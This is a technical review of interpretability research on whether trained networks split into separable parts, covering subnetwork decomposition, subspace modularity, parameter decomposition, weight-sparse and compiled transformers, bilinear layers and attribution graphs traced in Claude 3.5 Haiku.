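If we know that a network is a sum of 20 separate parts, a proof about it can take 40 cases instead of a million. Researchers don't have this information for trained networks, so they have begun to measure whether training produces separable parts. Their results depend heavily on how they define a part.

### One subnetwork per class

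Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define modularity as a contract between a classifier and a set of smaller networks cut out of it. Each small network scores how well an input fits one class, and the highest score decides the label. The contract has three conditions, with these thresholds in the experiments:

1. Near the original's decision boundaries, where a small change to an input can change its label, the small networks together give a different label from the original on at most 10 per cent of inputs.
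2. No two small networks overlap by more than 50 per cent. The overlap is the number of units (such as neurons or weights) that both use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses.
3. Each small network leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original.

Without the last two conditions, a set of identical copies would pass.

The SAVED method starts with one copy of the network per class. It finds inputs close to a decision boundary by altering an input until its label changes, then repeatedly halving the gap between the two versions. It then learns which neurons can be removed from each copy, leaving the weights of the others unchanged. Finally, it checks the contract on the 20% of sampled inputs with the smallest margins, where the margin is the difference between the two highest scores.

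The table gives results for BERT, a text-processing transformer, on the tasks DBPedia-14 (14 categories of text) and AG News (four categories). Wanda is an existing method for removing unimportant weights.

| Task | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 5.2% | 36% | Met |
| AG News | SAVED | 21.3% | 40% | Not met |
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED, favouring large weights at the start | 12.7% | 92% | Not met |
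| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 99% | Not met |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole neurons | 38.0% | 99% | Not met |

Wanda has the lowest disagreement in the table, at 1.0 per cent, but it kept almost exactly the same weights for every class, so its 14 parts are nearly identical. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10 in every configuration tried, because they kept their behaviour near the boundaries only when the parts overlapped almost completely. The paper gives no figures for these two results.

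SAVED's 36 per cent overlap is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share a quarter of its neurons and together use three quarters, so their overlap is 33 per cent. The second condition is therefore easy to meet when each part keeps only half the neurons. It is more impressive that such different halves still reproduce the labels. But the 14 halves together contain seven times as many neurons as the original, so they are a set of smaller classifiers running side by side rather than a division of one network into pieces.

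The individual parts are also less reliable than the whole. The worst of the 14 disagreed with the original about its own class on 50.7 per cent of low-margin texts. The final labels mostly stayed the same because the other parts' scores compensated. An engineer therefore can't study that part alone and trust the result, although the main purpose of a contract between parts is to make this possible.

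Lee and colleagues also offer a theorem to extend the measurement from their sample to all inputs near a boundary. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to raise the measured 5.2 per cent to an upper limit of 6.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is reasonable for new low-margin texts, but the proof treats low-margin samples as random draws from the neighbourhood of the boundary, and an input's margin does not measure its distance from the boundary. Suppose the margin grows by 0.1 per unit of distance on one side of a boundary and by 10 on the other. An input 5 units away on the first side has a margin of 0.5, while an input 0.2 units away on the second has a margin of 2, so ranking by margin would select the more distant input and miss the nearer one.

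Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that language transformers largely preserve their boundaries under decomposition, while results for vision models suggest "intrinsic barriers". The first claim rests on success in one of two tasks. For the second, a failed search does not show that no decomposition exists. Architecture alone cannot explain the difference between the language and vision results, because DeiT is also a transformer. Even the AG News failure may be specific to the setting, since the reported parts keep half the neurons and the contract would allow larger parts. Lee and colleagues also claim in the introduction that decomposition makes verification more efficient, but their evaluation does not test this, and they leave it to future work.

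### Separate neurons or separate directions

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers often miss modules because they look at one neuron at a time. They take a layer's activations, apply a linear map, and split the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They allow three kinds of map, each more permissive than the last:

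- **Separate neurons:** the map may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs neurons of its own.
- **Separate subspaces after a rotation:** each function may be spread over many neurons, provided that the directions it uses are at right angles to those of the other function.
- **Separate subspaces after a linear map:** the directions need not be at right angles, but the map must be reversible and may stretch space only to a limited degree.

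For example, suppose two neurons store quantities $p$ and $q$ along directions 60 degrees apart, so their values are $h_1 = p + q/2$ and $h_2 = 0.866\,q$. No rotation gives each quantity its own axis, but a linear map does, because $q = h_2/0.866$ and $p = h_1 - q/2$. Under superposition, even a linear map cannot give each concept its own axis, as in the earlier example of three concepts in a plane.

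The best evidence comes from small recurrent networks, in which Saha and colleagues deleted individual blocks and measured the effect on accuracy. In one experiment, ten networks of 256 neurons each received noisy signals about motion and colour, and an instruction about which to report. Intact networks were right on 87 per cent of trials for both motion and colour. Deleting the motion block cut accuracy on motion to 51 per cent, about the level of guessing, and left colour at 84 per cent. Deleting the colour block cut accuracy on colour to 56 per cent and left motion at 85 per cent.

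Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues score it by subtracting the larger of the two side effects (just under 4 points here) from the smaller of the two intended drops (31 points), which gives 0.28. Since guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, the score could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task. Neither reordering nor rotating the neurons produced a score much above zero.

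Another set of networks learned 11 tasks at once. The researchers tried to separate the task of reporting the direction opposite to a stimulus from the task of judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The table shows these scores for networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and results for Swin-Base, an image-processing transformer.

| Permitted map | Two tasks, tanh network | Style selectivity, Swin-Base | Content selectivity, Swin-Base |
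|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 |

With softplus, a smoothed ReLU, separate neurons alone gave a score of 0.59. So the activation function can determine whether modules line up with neurons.

A flexible enough map might create modules that the network doesn't have. Several controls suggest that this didn't happen. On the motion and colour task, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added. No linear map then scored above about 0.05. Modules therefore appeared only where the two functions had little in common. Even in the motion and colour networks, deleting everything outside the two blocks cut accuracy on both tasks to 72 per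 cent, so much of the computation belonged to neither block.

Saha and colleagues tested image and language models differently. They showed Swin-Base 100 scenes, each redrawn in 100 artistic styles, and looked up each picture's nearest neighbours within each block. Neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did, a ratio called style selectivity. A ratio of 1 would mean no separation. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the ResNets did not. In the language model GPT-2 XL, searching the block trained on meaning turned up sentences with matching grammar only about 5 per cent as often as searching the block trained on grammar.

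The abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation, but the researchers deleted blocks only in the recurrent networks. In the motion and colour networks, regression found one direction that predicted the motion signal and another that predicted colour, explaining 77 and 76 per cent of the variance respectively. Deleting either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A network can therefore store information along a direction without relying on it, and looking up neighbours shows only what a block stores. Saha and colleagues name tests of behaviour in vision and language models as a natural next step.

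### Do the two papers disagree?

The two studies mostly measured different things, although they seem to reach opposite conclusions about image models. Lee and colleagues required each class to have its own selection of neurons throughout the network, which is closest to the strictest of the three levels. At that level, Saha and colleagues also found almost no separation in image models. The studies also tested different functions. Content and style can vary independently, whereas recognising a cat and recognising a dog presumably share much of their computation, such as finding edges and fur. The recurrent networks did not separate when tasks shared computation, so one would expect image models not to separate ten classes of photo.

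The results for language models are harder to compare because the tests concerned different functions and different models. BERT passed one test with partly separate neurons, while reordering neurons in GPT-2 XL produced no separation.

A hierarchical description requires finding separate directions within each layer and knowing which weights connect the resulting blocks across layers. Separation in one layer can be lost in the next step. Suppose two neurons hold $p+q$ and $p-q$. A rotation separates $p$ from $q$ perfectly. But if the next step applies a ReLU to each neuron, the layer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, and no linear map recovers $p$. Saha and colleagues could separate grammar from meaning at every layer of GPT-2 XL, but this doesn't show that the grammar block of one layer feeds only the grammar block of the next.

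### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is a search for a network's parts in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that a network's weights, written as one long vector, determine everything the network computes, so its mechanisms should be vectors of the same kind that add up to that vector.

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Take the weight matrix

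$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight matrix can be split by columns, with one component for each input neuron, or into one component that responds only to the sum of the two inputs and one that responds only to their difference. Both splits reproduce the matrix exactly. If the two inputs are always equal, the column split needs both components, while the other split needs only one because the difference is zero. If only one input is ever active at a time, the column split needs fewer components. Parameter decomposition favors the split that needs the fewest components for each input the network receives.

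Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the latest version, VPD. Each component has the form $u_c v_c^{\top}$, which means that it reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A helper network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. The original weights are then replaced with

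$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

plus a small leftover matrix that should never matter. Training keeps the importances low while requiring that the model's output barely change for any permitted choice of the $m_c$. A component with importance 0 can be kept, deleted or partly deleted, in any combination with the others.

Two components that cancel each other out can be deleted together but not separately. Because this requirement covers every combination, VPD has to count both as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an earlier version sampled them at random. VPD also searches for the combination that does the most damage.

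According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks, even when these are in superposition or spread across several neurons, attention heads or layers. They also describe a toy design for which simply counting important components would fail. It packs 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, so that eight circuits at a time add up to a single component. Counting gives no reason to separate the eight circuits, so VPD also penalises components for being important too often.

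The decomposed network is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Decomposing its 24 weight matrices produced 9,972 active components, of which 205 are important for a typical token. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one pair in an attention layer detects "it" with a linking verb such as "is".

When the researchers kept only the important components, the model's loss on new text rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had a loss in that range after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the omitted components contain much of what it learned later.

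The search for damaging combinations resembles the first of the four tests, which requires a bound that holds in every permitted case. VPD does not pass it. The average divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8. Some combinations of the "unimportant" components can therefore ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the lack of robustness, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

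The full description is also no smaller than the network. Each component contains 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so together they contain 15 to 38 million, compared with about 28 million weights in the original matrices. The description is smaller when it covers one token at a time, since 205 components contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers.

### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report that VPD works much worse on bigger models. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. To measure how readable the components were, they gave a language model five texts, four on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With VPD components, the language model succeeded 37 per cent of the time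 for GPT-2 small but only 22 per cent for Qwen. Cao and colleagues trained these VPD components themselves, so better tuning might improve the results.

Their own method, ASPD, scored 68 per cent on GPT-2 small and 57 per cent on Qwen. It learns a set of features in the activations and assigns each one a component that is active only when that feature is present. The components must reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD evaluates components by the model's final output, many layers later.

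Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together into components and traced connections between them. Two components are likely to be connected if they are active on the same text and one writes along the direction that the other reads. In the eighth layer, for example, a component that responds to news in general receives input from one that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox. This connection looks like a small piece of a hierarchical description. The complete set has 442,368 components and contains about 12 times as many numbers as the matrices it describes.

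Deleting selected ASPD components from Qwen's weights affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's components. But ASPD's requirements are weaker than VPD's. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's objectives for matching the original weights and for surviving arbitrary deletions, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out. ASPD's training therefore tests only what happens when all the inactive components are switched off together. Engineers who want to delete a single component for safety still need a limit on how much that deletion can change the rest of the model's behaviour.

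## Networks trained or compiled to have separable parts

Ordinary training rarely produces networks with cleanly separable parts, so some researchers design for them. They constrain the network during training, choose an architecture that they can decompose with algebra, or skip training and compile a known program into weights. These networks are easier to interpret, but some of them take far more compute to train.

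### Holding most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code with nearly all weights at zero. After every training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. If a table held 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and the program kept two weights, it would keep 0.9 and −0.5. A zeroed weight can return if later steps move it far enough from zero. The share of weights kept starts at 100 per cent and usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

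In a sparse model, most weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Sparsity also removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because a rotation would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights. In ordinary transformers, that freedom makes single channels hard to interpret.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could do the task while every other component was frozen at its average value over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted the training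 text equally well.

The simplest circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. The opening quotation mark sets one of two channels, depending on its type.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is positive for either type of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
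3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. A positive copy raises the score of the double quote, and a negative copy raises the score of the single quote.

If the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens, the mark gets $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95 per cent, of the attention, so the copy is nearly perfect. The full model performs severely worse on the task when the circuit is deleted.

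This circuit is about as readable as any part of a language model has been, but its behavior has not been proven. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could carry other signals on other inputs. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the training text. A contract for this circuit would need a bound on what those 32 connections can contribute, which the paper does not provide.

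A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. One open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so a long nested list can look shallower than a short flat one. Understanding this mechanism let Gao and colleagues correctly predict that the full model would fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

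### What pruning can get wrong

The forum post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeats the experiment on three tasks in English. On two of them, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and on the third only some of the sparse models did. The author also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it should follow a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can therefore produce a behaviour that the full model lacks. Forty components can be kept or deleted in about a trillion combinations, and some of these will produce almost any chosen output.

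In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo ran, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the person named first. If the two names have different genders, the model can get this right by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. Pruning only on sentences with names of different genders, from 100 different random starts, reached the target in 77 runs. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model gets 81 per cent of those same-gender sentences right, so it cannot be relying on the second rule.

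The author blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The author deleted components by setting them to zero, which is harsher than freezing them at their averages. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires that replacing a supposedly irrelevant component's value with its value on any other text leave the network's behavior unchanged.

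*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) interprets individual weights without first choosing a task. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and a program checks the account on new text. The accounts passed for 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and for 5 to 9 per cent in two dense ones. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no account that passed.

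### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Nobody deploys weight-sparse models, so Gao and colleagues tried to use one to explain a dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", small maps that translate activations from one model to the other before each attention layer and neuron layer. The training objective favors runs that start in one model, switch to the other, and still produce the dense model's output.

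They tested this on a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and translated the change through a bridge, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tells `while True` from `return True` had a weaker effect. These results, which the paper calls preliminary, show that the bridges locate usable directions in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answers by the same steps.

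In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead start from the dense weights and approximate each table as a product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. For example, a 4-by-4 table of ones has 16 nonzero weights, but it is the product of a column and a row of four ones each, so a single intermediate unit with eight connections can replace all 16. Real tables have no exact factors this sparse, so the method minimises the error on typical activations.

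Yan and colleagues replaced one table at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They typically needed fewer connections per circuit than the methods they compared against, and less than 1 per cent of the data. In GPT-2 small they replaced all 48 attention and neuron tables at once, but had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors of the separate tables add up. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts with a trained model, and reports making its attention patterns sparse without increasing its loss, while leaving the other layers unchanged.

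### Compiled transformers

A compiled transformer is built from a description of what it computes, rather than described after training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, the transformer-like language described earlier, into transformer weights. The compiler lists the program's variables and works out which values each can take. It then builds an attention head or a group of neurons for each operation, assigns these to layers, reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weights.

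One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", a group of neurons marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the 14 numbers in the residual stream, 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the share.

Nobody can compile a chatbot like this, because nobody can write the program. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can compare a method's result with the program, while a trained network usually has no known answer to compare with. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to read programs from compiled weights. That network recovered more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its outputs did the same job as the original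 program.

That test is easier than the real problem, because the compiler always arranges its weights in the same orderly way and never puts two variables in superposition. Lindner and colleagues made their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features the program did not need and stored less important ones in superposition.

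### Testing methods on a model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Sparse Transformer*, using a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on each token, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87 per cent of the time about whether new text would activate it, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

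The researchers compared two ways of finding parts in the middle layer. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the layer's output, and a transcoder learns to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. For each true vector, the researchers found the closest learned vector and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The closest of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24.

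The transcoder did better, but a cosine of 0.71 still means an angle of about 45 degrees. Its error in predicting the layer's output was only 1 per cent of the variance. Even a replacement of the correct size can therefore reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly with parts that are far from the real ones.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a small logical network with a known structure. A cross-layer transcoder is a version whose features can write to several later layers at once. Suppose the real network computes $p$ from the input, $q$ from $p$, and the answer from $q$. The transcoder may replace this chain with a direct step from the input to the answer. The outputs agree, but an engineer who relied on the explanation would not know that changing $p$ changes the answer. (The next section covers what researchers have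 found with such tools in large models.)

### Bilinear layers

Another approach is to replace the switches. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that multiply two weighted sums of the input instead of applying a ReLU:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Any output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. A standard theorem of linear algebra turns this into a sum of squares with no cross terms,

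$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2,$$

in which the directions $v_i$, called eigenvectors, are at right angles and each number $\lambda_i$, an eigenvalue, gives the strength of one term. For instance, the product $x_1x_2$ equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. The decomposition is exact, and computing it takes only the weights.

In networks that classify handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of terms per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network to recognise images similar to a secret target image or its negative. The decomposition gave one dominant eigenvector, a picture of the target. Earlier researchers had needed the training data and a hint to solve the same puzzle for a conventional network.

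The largest models Pearce and colleagues analysed were language models with up to 16 layers. In a six-layer model, they found a feature that responds to phrases like "not bad" and makes positive words more likely. Two eigenvectors predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66. For language models, the method needs a list of meaningful output directions. They took this list from sparse autoencoders, so part of the description still depends on a tool that may find the wrong parts.

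A simplified description of a bilinear layer comes with an error bound, which is unusual. If the largest omitted eigenvalue has size $\lambda$, leaving out the small terms changes the output by at most $\lambda\|x\|^2$ for every input, where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. Pearce and colleagues suggest proving bounds of this kind but do not do so. The bound may also be much larger than the typical error. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs, scaled as is common in transformers so that $\|x\|^2 = 512$, and the 510 omitted eigenvalues are all 0.01 in size with random signs. The worst error is then about 5, while a typical error is about 0.4.

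Stacked bilinear layers are harder to decompose. Two layers give products of four inputs and 16 give products of 65,536, not counting the attention layers in between. Pearce and colleagues therefore decompose one layer at a time.

### What the structure costs

| Imposed structure | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights zero | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for equal ability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
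| Eight active neurons per layer | Eight times as many neurons for equal loss | Five layers |
| Bilinear layers | Equal loss for equal training time; slightly worse for equal data | 16 layers |
| Named concepts before the output | Benchmark average within about 10 per cent of similar-sized models | 8 billion parameters |

The last row is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs and described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Just before the output, the model expresses its activations as a sum of directions for named concepts plus a remainder, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If the word "aspirin" scores 7, for example, 4 might come from medicine, 2 from pain and 1 from the remainder. The models it was compared with were trained with 2 to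 16 times as much compute, so the 10 per cent gap cannot be attributed to the concepts alone.

The relative overhead of this design seems to shrink with scale. The concept module holds 4 per cent of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues project under 1 per cent for the largest models. They also report that the penalty stayed small and fixed as compute grew a thousandfold. These are the developer's own figures. The overhead is low partly because most of the network is still an ordinary transformer, and the sum does not explain how that transformer identified medicine as relevant.

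Weight sparsity restricts the whole network, and the resulting loss of ability shows no sign of disappearing. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total size, every increase in sparsity reduced a model's ability. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as a challenge.

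Hardware is part of the reason that networks with mostly zero weights are inefficient to train. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which can skip scattered zeros. A model with nine tenths of its weights removed would need a tenth of the multiplications but do them about a sixteenth as fast, so it would take longer than the full model. Training also has to calculate updates for the zeroed weights, in case some should become nonzero again.

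Developers are unlikely to accept such a cost for a leading model, since a hundredfold increase would turn a 100-million-dollar training run into a 10-billion-dollar one. Gao and colleagues say that training leading models this way will be infeasible. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which mechanisms to look for in other models. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a dense one on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post about the paper (2025), asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

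The collision-avoidance controllers, however, are so small that training a sparse one could cost a thousand times as much as training a dense one and still be cheap for an aircraft programme. Gao and colleagues trained only language models, and it is not yet known whether a sparse controller would perform as well as a dense one or be easier to verify.

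## Features and circuits observed in large language models

The large models in daily use have dense weights and no deliberately designed parts, so researchers train a second, more interpretable network to imitate part of a model. They identify features in the second network, then test on the original model whether those features do what they seem to do. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which has applied it to its own Claude models.

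### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $h$ at one point in a model and tries to reproduce them from a few active features:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activity of one feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\phi$ is a ReLU or something similar that sets weak values to zero. There are many more features than neurons, and training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. A typical objective is to minimise

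$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i,$$

where the directions all have length 1, the first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity.

The first section described three concepts represented as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder that used those directions as its features would perfectly reproduce the input when one concept is active, but would return the input vector at half its length when two are active.

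A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but its output has to match what a layer of neurons produces from $h$. It therefore describes a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder describes what the model stores at one point. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that many published interpretations of language models are interpretations of such substitute models rather than the language models themselves.

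### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw a graph of how a model arrived at one particular word on one particular prompt. They build it in five steps:

1. **Replace the neurons.** They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's neurons and of every later layer's. The imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$.
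2. **Add error terms.** They run the real model on the prompt and add the difference between its outputs and the transcoder's to each layer, as a constant.
3. **Fix the attention patterns.** They hold the attention weights, and the divisors in layer normalisation, at the values they take on this prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.
4. **Trace linear effects.** The effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is $a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route from one to the other. If a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions from all sources sum to exactly what $t$ receives.
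5. **Prune.** They take the size of each effect, rescale the effects on each node so that they sum to 1, and call the resulting table $P$. The matrix $P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I$ then gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.

Pruning is necessary because the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The default settings remove about 90 per cent of the nodes and 99.8 per cent of the connections, and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. For a prompt asking for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

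After the third step, the graph's underlying network gives exactly the same outputs as the model on the chosen prompt, but only because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder missed. Those terms would be wrong for any other prompt, so testing the transcoder without them is a better measure of how well it matches the model. Ameisen and colleagues did this on an 18-layer research model, using words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Their largest transcoder, with ten million features, gave the same most likely word as the model half the time. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, and its error was 21.7 per cent, with 235 features active per token.

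### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Haiku. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised the answer.

The researchers labelled the features by looking at text that activates them, and grouped similar ones by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both chains lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses these steps, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

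So far this describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by pushing groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it name things that are not capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". "Texas" appears nowhere in the prompt, so this is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital.

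In such a test, the useful evidence comes from effects on features several steps away and on the final answer. With attention fixed, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost bound to appear, because it follows from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

The graph for adding 36 and 59 shows two calculations running in parallel. One set of features looks up the last digit (6 and 9 give 5), and another estimates that the total is about 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so this explanation is incomplete. The mechanism is messier than the one in the small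 network that adds on a circle, and nobody has a formula for it that covers every sum.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One cause of failure is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". Error terms are another cause, and they affected a prompt of a kind that a safety team would especially want to understand. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error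 term, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

### Concepts within concepts

A hierarchical description needs both general and specific features, but sparse training tends to favor the specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no "say during" feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

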